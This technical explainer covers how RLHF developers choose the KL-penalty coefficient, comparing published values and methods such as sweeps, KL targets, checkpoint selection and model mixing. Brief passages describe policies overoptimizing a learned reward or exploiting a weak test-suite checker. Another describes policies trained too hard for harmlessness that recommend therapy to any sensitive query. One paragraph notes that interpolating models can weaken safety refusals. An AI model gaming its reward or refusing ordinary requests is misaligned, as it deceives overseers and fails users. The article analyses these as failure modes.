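| First version | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 1.8 nats | 0.63 |
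| Third version | 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 nats | 0.38 |
| Third version | 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 nats | 0.66 |
| Third version | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19 nats | 0.95 |
| Fourth version | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18 nats | 0.90 |
| Fourth version | 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14 nats | 0.70 |

The three runs with the third reward model are the fairest to compare because they started from the same supervised policy. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL by five, close to the factor of four that the formula for normally distributed rewards predicts at the optimum. The closeness may be partly luck, since real runs usually stop before the optimum and these may have differed in length.

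The coefficient fell as the reward model improved, and the policies supplied some of the new training data. The fourth reward model was trained on about 65,000 comparisons. More than 8,000 of them were between two summaries from the same policy, which was either 9.4 or 19 nats from the supervised model. The final policy was 18 nats from the supervised model, and the reward model had already been trained on many summaries from about that distance. A developer who copies β = 0.05 without collecting such data leaves out the earlier steps of this process.

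The two projects used different methods and reward scales, but they also seem to have allowed about the same drift per token. The task called for summaries shorter than 48 tokens, so the final divergences of 14 to 18 nats are at least 0.29 to 0.38 nats per token. Ziegler's earlier controller targets of 6 and 10 nats over 24 tokens come to 0.25 and 0.42.

### Later projects copied the formula but changed the value

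The book-summarization project took its hyperparameters from Stiennon and colleagues, then adjusted the KL coefficient. The researchers say they chose it "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a KL range they considered reasonable. They tried 0.01 and 0.03 early on and settled on 0.02 for most runs. In effect, they adjusted the coefficient by hand between runs, as an adaptive controller does automatically between batches. The appendix describing this choice doesn't give the KL range they aimed for, which would be more useful to another developer than the coefficient.

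*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and used the same KL coefficient of 0.02 about six months later. The KL penalty was one of several restraints on the policy. Early runs had become worse at public reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP, so the researchers mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. They multiplied the gradients from this text by 27.8. They also averaged the policy's weights over training, with a decay rate of 0.992, to smooth out sudden changes.

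Each of these restraints could allow a smaller β. Training was also fairly short, with 256,000 responses compared with 1 million for Stiennon and colleagues and 2 million for Ziegler and colleagues. As the earlier calculations showed, the effects of small coefficients differ less in short runs.

Values of β are usually hard to compare on their own, but some of these share a unit. Stiennon and colleagues, the InstructGPT project and Anthropic all trained reward models so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that people will prefer one response to the other. None of them rescaled the scores afterwards, so their coefficients are in log-odds per nat of KL divergence.

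At β = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 18 nats, the penalty is 0.9. The policy's responses must score 0.9 higher on average to offset it, and the reward model predicts that people would prefer a response with that advantage 71 percent of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for 18 nats would be 0.36, which corresponds to a preference of 59 percent.

The unit of reward is only approximate. When labelers disagree more often, the reward model's scores differ less, so a given β penalizes movement from the reference policy more strongly relative to the reward. Still, a drop in β from 0.05 to 0.001 is much too large to explain by differences in labeling alone.

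### Anthropic's nearly absent penalty

Anthropic trained its assistant with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The researchers expected the penalty to have very little effect during most of training, because the KL was typically below 100 nats, and wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Even at 100 nats the penalty is only 0.1, and a reward difference of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5 percent. The KL would have to reach 900 nats to match the penalty of 0.9 on Stiennon's final policy.

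They say there was no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, had done so. They thought a reward that punished bad behavior more strongly might work better, but did not test one. The reward scale, which determines what β means, therefore came from earlier practice.

If the penalty had almost no effect, the researchers needed other ways to detect or prevent overoptimization. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimized policies against one model while checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The researchers also had crowdworkers compare saved versions of the policy, and they collected new comparisons from the latest policies to retrain the reward model.

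One experiment isolated the value of the new comparisons by keeping the training settings and the amount of data the same. One reward model was trained on only the original comparisons, and the other on an even mixture of the original comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n samples, and comparisons from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

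Despite these measures, many policies at an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A stronger KL penalty might have reduced the repetition, but it would also have held back helpfulness, which they thought the policy could still improve.

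Anthropic used a near-zero penalty with a learned reward model years before the current recipes with verifiable rewards. It was also collecting new comparisons as its policies improved, so other pipelines may still have needed the penalty. Some runs, especially with smaller models, became unstable, and the researchers cut them short.

### Several rounds of training in Llama 2

A single β can also apply to only a small part of a pipeline. *Llama 2* (2023) covers five successive versions of Meta's chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and trains on the best one. This method has no KL coefficient. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the responses, and the smaller models trained on the ones selected.

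Meta then added PPO with a KL penalty, starting from the model produced by rejection sampling. If that starting model was also the reference, as is usual, the measured KL left out all the drift from earlier rounds. The KL in the last stage could therefore be low even if the model had moved far from where it was before any preference training. A complete disclosure would have to give the reference policy for each round as well as β.

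### Why recent recipes dropped the penalty

According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models with verifiable rewards dropped the KL penalty so that the models could learn faster. The recipe for GLM-5, an open-weight model released in 2026, dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement". The recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, include neither a penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, also ended with β = 0, after its developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

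Speed is a plausible reason for omitting the KL penalty. The penalty slows any change away from the reference policy, including useful change, and computing it requires running the reference policy on every response. Omitting it saves that computation and the memory the reference policy would occupy.

Lambert adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. A policy cannot raise its score with flattering language if a checker looks only at the final answer. It can still exploit a bad checker, such as a test suite that misses an obvious bug.

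The earlier theory also suggests that lowering a very small β to zero changes little when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 20 percent of the time, the optimal policy's KL divergence from it is at most 1.61 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty at that distance is 0.0016, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Even if the reference policy succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy's penalty is at most about 0.009.

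Real policies can drift further than these limits without earning more reward, and a penalty would then pull them back. Lambert shows a public training run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with GRPO and β = 0 for about a million responses. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert considers healthy. In this run, at least, the KL did not keep growing steadily without a penalty.

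Another argument is that reinforcement learning already limits drift because the policy learns from its own responses. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model. The KL between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the trained model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. He also cites a study by Chu and colleagues that tested a visual-navigation model on changed instructions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 percent.

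These results compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They are a good reason to expect less forgetting from reinforcement learning, but they don't directly test whether adding a KL penalty would reduce forgetting further. Testing that would require runs with and without the penalty that reach the same performance on the new task.

Developers of agents also worry more about a different divergence, between the model being trained and the model that generated the samples. The two can differ because long tasks can outlast several training updates, and because the generation software can assign slightly different probabilities from the training software. Newer recipes limit this divergence, and GLM-5, the Kimi models and a method called DPPO do so by ignoring the gradient from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two.

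In TMax, instability increased on tasks with more than 10 assistant turns and was absent on tasks with fewer than 5. This helps explain why the change came with agents. But the new limits apply to each update, so they don't cap how far the policy eventually moves from the reference.

Some pipelines still use a KL penalty when a learned model provides the reward. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* used a coefficient of 0.001 for PPO on Anthropic's published comparisons, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Anthropic used the same coefficient in 2022 but with a different reward model, so the two penalties may differ in strength.

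### Software defaults and where they end up

OpenAI's 2019 code had a class for Ziegler's controller, and Hugging Face's training library, TRL, later included one with the same purpose. Lambert notes that TRL still had the class in version 0.11.4, but that its developers deleted it in a later rewrite. Other libraries, including PyTorch's TorchRL and OpenDILab's LightRFT, still provide code for the controller.

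Since TRL removed its adaptive KL controller, users who want one must write it themselves or keep an old version. The removal is weak evidence about whether such controllers work, because maintainers may delete a feature not only when it gives poor results but also when few people use it or it complicates the code.

Open-instruct, the training code behind the OLMo run, applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss. Stiennon and colleagues also used 0.05 but subtracted the penalty from the reward. The two placements act differently, as explained earlier, so the shared value doesn't mean the penalties are equally strong.

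The OLMo run used open-instruct but set β to 0 instead of the library's default of 0.05. Users don't always keep a library's default, so counting the libraries with a positive default would overstate how often people train with a KL penalty.

Some experiments still use default coefficients. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes. The researchers lacked the computing resources to tune β for this method, so they kept a default of 0.05, which they credit to Huang and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues used the same value, so it may ultimately come from their work on Reddit summaries.

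The default probably didn't favor the new method here. The researchers tuned β for the ordinary PPO baseline, which improved its gold reward but still left it below the new method. Since the new method was untuned, its advantage is more convincing than if only the new method had been tuned. Tuning it might have widened the gap, so the experiment doesn't show the full difference between the methods.

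The same paper also describes a variant that replaced the reference policy with the previous iteration's policy each time the reward model was retrained. The researchers note that this effectively weakens the penalty, because each iteration measures divergence from a more recent starting point. Two runs with β = 0.05 can therefore allow very different total drift if only one updates its reference.

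The PPO experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* used a modified version of the reference trainer in veRL, another open-source library. The paper lists the KL coefficient as "0.001 (fixed)" without explaining the choice. That is understandable, since PPO is not the subject of the paper, but a later researcher looking for a standard value could easily count this setting as independent support for 0.001.

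### What the disclosures leave out

Most rows in the first table give β but not the resulting KL. Only Stiennon and colleagues report a measured KL for every PPO policy they list. Anthropic gives a typical upper bound on the KL alongside its coefficient, and Ziegler gives only the KL values that the controllers targeted. Readers who want to match the drift in the other projects have to guess it.

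Publications also often leave out which other coefficients were tried. "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" lists the three values tested, and the InstructGPT paper reports a sweep in which values near 0.02 did well. Most other entries in the table give only the final value, so readers can't tell whether it was the best of twenty or the first that didn't fail, which affects how much they should trust it.

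The older papers document reward scales better, but they usually give only an average. Judging the strength of a penalty also requires the standard deviation of the reward on the reference policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues set this standard deviation to 1, which makes their coefficients the easiest to interpret, even without a final KL value.

The entries from OpenAI and Anthropic all date from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how the two companies train their current models. More recent information comes mainly from developers who publish their weights or training code, and closed laboratories may train differently. For example, a closed laboratory that relies on human preferences for style and safety could still use a KL penalty with those rewards but none for mathematics or programming.

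Recipes without a reference policy are even harder to compare. The OLMo run had no KL penalty, but its developers still logged the KL, so they could see how far the policy had moved. Training without a reference policy produces no such measurement. Developers could compute the KL afterwards by running the original model over the final model's responses, and publishing it would let others compare the result with older work.

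## How do practitioners choose a coefficient or a target?

Published coefficients rarely transfer, so most developers find their own by trial and error. They can train with several values of β, pick a KL target after reading samples, or choose among checkpoints from one run. They can also approximate the effect of other coefficients without further training by mixing a trained model with its reference model.

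### Sweeping β

To start a sweep, the developer samples responses from the reference policy, scores them and divides the reward by its standard deviation. That standard deviation should be measured across several responses to the same prompt. A reward model may score every answer to an easy prompt above every answer to a hard one, but such differences don't affect the optimum because the policy controls only the responses. If differences between prompts make up half of the total variance and the code divides by the total standard deviation, the optimal KL at a given β is half of what the formula for normally distributed rewards predicts.

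The values of β to try should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With normally distributed rewards, doubling β divides the optimal KL by four. If each value is twice the last, some run should therefore come within a factor of two of the best KL, which sacrifices less than 10 percent of the possible gain on the gold-reward curve of Gao and colleagues. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 then takes eight runs. Spacing the values about a factor of three apart takes only five, but the nearest run can then differ from the best KL by a factor of 3.2 and lose up to 25 percent of the gain.

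The main drawback of a sweep is the compute it requires. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, one run with a 1-billion-parameter model took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. Testing eight coefficients with three seeds each would take about 480 GPU-hours at that rate, and current models are much larger. The researchers didn't have enough compute for large sweeps or many repeats. When they varied the coefficient, the final reward did not rise steadily with the final KL, which they attribute to noise in training.

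The evaluation adds more noise. The same paper compared two algorithms at each coefficient on 32 prompts per dataset, showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders. A win rate from 32 prompts can have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points from 1,000 prompts. Picking the best of eight noisy results also tends to overestimate the winner's win rate. If all eight coefficients were equally good, the highest win rate on 1,000 prompts would exceed the true rate by about 2 points on average, so the chosen model needs a second test on new prompts.

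Researchers also use sweeps to compare algorithms. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies β to plot reward against KL for each method on three datasets, and reports that its own method gets more reward at a lower KL. However, the KL reported for that method combines divergences from the initial policy and the current policy, so it isn't the ordinary KL from the reference. The curves also don't show which point on them is best.

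### Choosing a target from samples

To choose a target KL, a developer first collects responses to the same prompts at several divergences, such as 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 nats. A single run with a weak KL penalty can produce all of them. People then compare the responses without knowing the divergence of each, and the developer sets the target near the point where they stop preferring the more heavily trained policy. In later runs, a controller keeps the KL at that target.

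This takes one training run and some hours of reading. Readers easily spot repetition or flattery, but they may miss false claims, and they can't see a loss of variety unless they read many responses to the same prompt. The samples can also be misleading, because a controller that holds a policy at 12 nats for a thousand updates lets training keep optimizing it for higher scores at that distance. The policy may end up worse than the checkpoint that only passed through 12 nats, so practitioners should read samples again at the end of the controlled run.

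Practitioners need to reset the KL target when response length changes. Keeping the same total KL allows less drift per token in longer responses, while keeping the same KL per token lets the total grow. Neither approach is always right. A change of tone affects every sentence, so its KL grows with length, but a decision to refuse a request happens once and adds about the same KL to a long response as to a short one. The two approaches give a range of targets, and practitioners can read new samples from runs within it.

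A new task can require a new KL target even if responses stay the same length, because a behavior that is rare under the reference model takes more KL to adopt than a common one. Replacing the reference model also requires a new target.

### Picking a checkpoint

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) say in *WARP* that practitioners typically stop early, at a point on the training trajectory that suits their use. The developer trains once with a weak penalty, saves checkpoints, and plots the held-out quality of each against its KL. Comparing ten checkpoints this way takes one training run and ten evaluations, whereas comparing ten coefficients takes ten training runs and ten evaluations.

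The best checkpoint depends on what the developer measures. Lin and colleagues tracked a model through training and found that its translation and reading comprehension declined as the reward rose, while its accuracy on common-sense questions first improved and then fell. A sensible rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest KL whose quality is within sampling error of the best. The small apparent loss in quality may be noise, and the lower KL usually preserves more of the original model's abilities.

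All the checkpoints come from one seed and one path, so another run may peak elsewhere.

### Imitating another coefficient without retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to approximate a sweep with a single trained model. The optimal policy for β is the reference tilted by exp(r/β), so the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the tilt for a coefficient of β/λ. Therefore

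π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_β(y)^λ

The formula doesn't require a reward model, and it gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 approximate a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and values above 1 approximate a weaker one.

Normalizing the combined distribution would require summing over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues combine the two models' next-token distributions instead. In code, they multiply the trained model's logits (its raw scores for each token) by λ, multiply the reference model's logits by 1 − λ, and add the results.

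Suppose a response has two tokens and begins with "Yes" or "No". The reference generates "Yes" 20 percent of the time, and a model trained at β = 0.1 generates it 60 percent of the time. Setting λ = 2 approximates training at β = 0.05. The weight for "Yes" is then 0.6²/0.2 = 1.8 and the weight for "No" is 0.4²/0.8 = 0.2, so the mixture generates "Yes" 90 percent of the time.

Whether 90 percent is right depends on the second token. Suppose every ending after "Yes" has the same reward, while "No" can lead to a rare, high-reward ending. After "No", the reference model produces that ending 2 percent of the time and the trained model 50 percent. The table compares the exact formula for whole responses with the token-by-token version.

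| Response | Reference | Trained, β = 0.1 | Exact, λ = 2 | Token by token, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 20% | 60% | 41% | 90% |
| "No", excellent ending | 1.6% | 20% | 57% | 9.8% |
| "No", ordinary ending | 78.4% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

The exact policy usually starts with "No" because the best response does. The token-by-token version favors "Yes" because it extrapolates the change in the first token without accounting for what can follow. Interpolating between two models is safer than extrapolating beyond one of them. With λ = 0.5, which interpolates to approximate β = 0.2, the two versions nearly agree, at 43 and 38 percent for "Yes".

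The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum for β. In the earlier idealized example, 500 updates at β = 0.1 reached a KL of 7.7 nats. Mixing that policy with the reference at λ = 2 gives 31 nats, but retraining at β = 0.05 for another 500 updates would reach only 9.8. A developer who uses mixing to plan a new run should therefore match the KL of the preferred mixture instead of copying its nominal coefficient.

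### How well the imitation works

Liu and colleagues compared mixed models with models they retrained at the corresponding coefficients. For Reddit summaries, they trained a model at β = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate coefficients from 0.2 to 0.01. When a language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, and both did better with coefficients below 0.1. A second test measured how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred. On this test, the gap between the mixed and retrained models widened as λ grew.

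After DPO training on the same task at β = 0.1, mixing suggested a larger coefficient, although 0.1 had been too strong a penalty with the other algorithm.

For Zephyr-7B, a public chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, the mixtures scored about as well at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then retrained the model at β = 0.2, the coefficient that corresponds to λ = 0.5.

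| Model | MT-Bench | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | not listed | 36.47 | 43.58 |
| β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 57.45 |
| β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 54.72 |

Doubling β recovered most of the lost mathematics performance but slightly reduced performance on the other two tests. An evaluation of chat quality alone would have missed this benefit, which is a good reason to prefer the lower KL when quality is nearly equal.

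Mixing can also undo safety training. In one example, the model before DPO gave an explanation of how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1/6, the mixture's response disclaimed support for crime but still included a general overview, and at λ = 1 the response advised against the idea. At λ = 10, the text began to lose coherence. Anyone who lowers λ to recover other skills should test refusals again.

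Running two models doubles the memory and time needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using mixtures to find promising coefficients and then retraining only with those. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. It also relies on an approximation, mixing the two models at each step.

### Mixing weights instead of probabilities

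Averaging the two models' parameters is cheaper because it produces one ordinary model:

θ = (1 − η) · θ_ref + η · θ_trained

No exact formula connects η to β, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. The developer has to measure the KL and quality of each averaged model. On Zephyr, averaging parameters worked worse than mixing logits.

In experiments with rejection sampling, Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave a better balance of reward and retained abilities than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes in the weights. They also tried adding pretraining text to RLHF, up to four times as much as the RLHF data, but this beat averaging only on reading comprehension.

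Ramé and colleagues use the same interpolation as the last step of their method, lowering η from 1 to 0 to trace a curve of reward against KL. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this curve was better than that of an ordinary training run. However, they first merged several separately trained policies, so the improvement doesn't come from interpolation alone. Training those extra policies takes a lot of compute, but once they are merged, trying another η requires only an evaluation.

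### Signs that a run is going wrong

Lambert says that practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. A normal KL depends on response length and task, so there is no universal threshold, and the best comparison is an earlier healthy run with similar responses. The table adds other signs that follow from how the penalty and the controller work.

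| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| KL clearly above zero before the first update | The code loads the wrong reference or scores the two models under different settings | Compare weights, temperature and dropout |
| KL jumps suddenly | A bug, an oversized update or the start of a collapse | Read the responses with the largest log-ratios |
| KL rises while held-out quality falls | Overoptimization | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
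| KL rises while the reward stays flat | Drift that earns nothing | Lower the learning rate or add a small penalty |
| β falls to its lower bound | The policy can't reach the target by earning reward | Lower the target or replace it with a limit |
| β rises to its upper bound | The target is too low, the reward scale has grown, or the penalty isn't reaching the policy | Check the reward's spread and the penalty's place in the code |

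The easiest check is to measure the KL before the first update, when a policy that starts as a copy of the reference should have a KL of zero apart from rounding errors. A gradual rise later is normal.

### Two worked decisions

Suppose a developer has a learned reward model for chat whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 among responses to the same prompt. One training run with a weak KL penalty gives the following hypothetical results, with win rates measured against the reference model on 1,000 prompts.

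| KL | Win rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 56% | 40% |
| 6 nats | 62% | 40% |
| 12 nats | 64% | 38% |
| 24 nats | 63% | 33% |
| 48 nats | 54% | 24% |

The win rates at 6, 12 and 24 nats are too close to separate reliably, so the 6-nat checkpoint is a good choice. If it also passes a test on new prompts, the developer can keep it without choosing a β.

If the project needs more runs, the formula for normal rewards gives a starting coefficient of 1.2/√(2 · 6), or about 0.35. Real runs often stop short of the optimum, so 0.17 is worth trying too. A fixed β is simplest while the reward model stays the same. If the developer plans to retrain the reward model during the run, the reward scale may change, so a controller with a target of 6 nats and an initial β of 0.35 is safer.

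When the task is mathematics and an answer key provides the reward, β = 0 is a reasonable first choice. A KL target is a poor choice because of the windup described earlier. The developer should still keep the reference model, measure the KL of saved checkpoints, and test the model on unseen problems and unrelated skills. Counting how many problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts can reveal a loss of variety that does not show up in average accuracy.

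If chat quality falls, the remedy that takes the least compute to try is averaging the trained model's weights with the reference model's. If that fails, the next step is to train at β = 0.001 and 0.01. As shown earlier, coefficients this small barely limit the accuracy of the optimal policy when the reward is right-or-wrong. If accuracy drops at β = 0.01, the likely cause is therefore slower learning, and a longer run may recover the lost accuracy.
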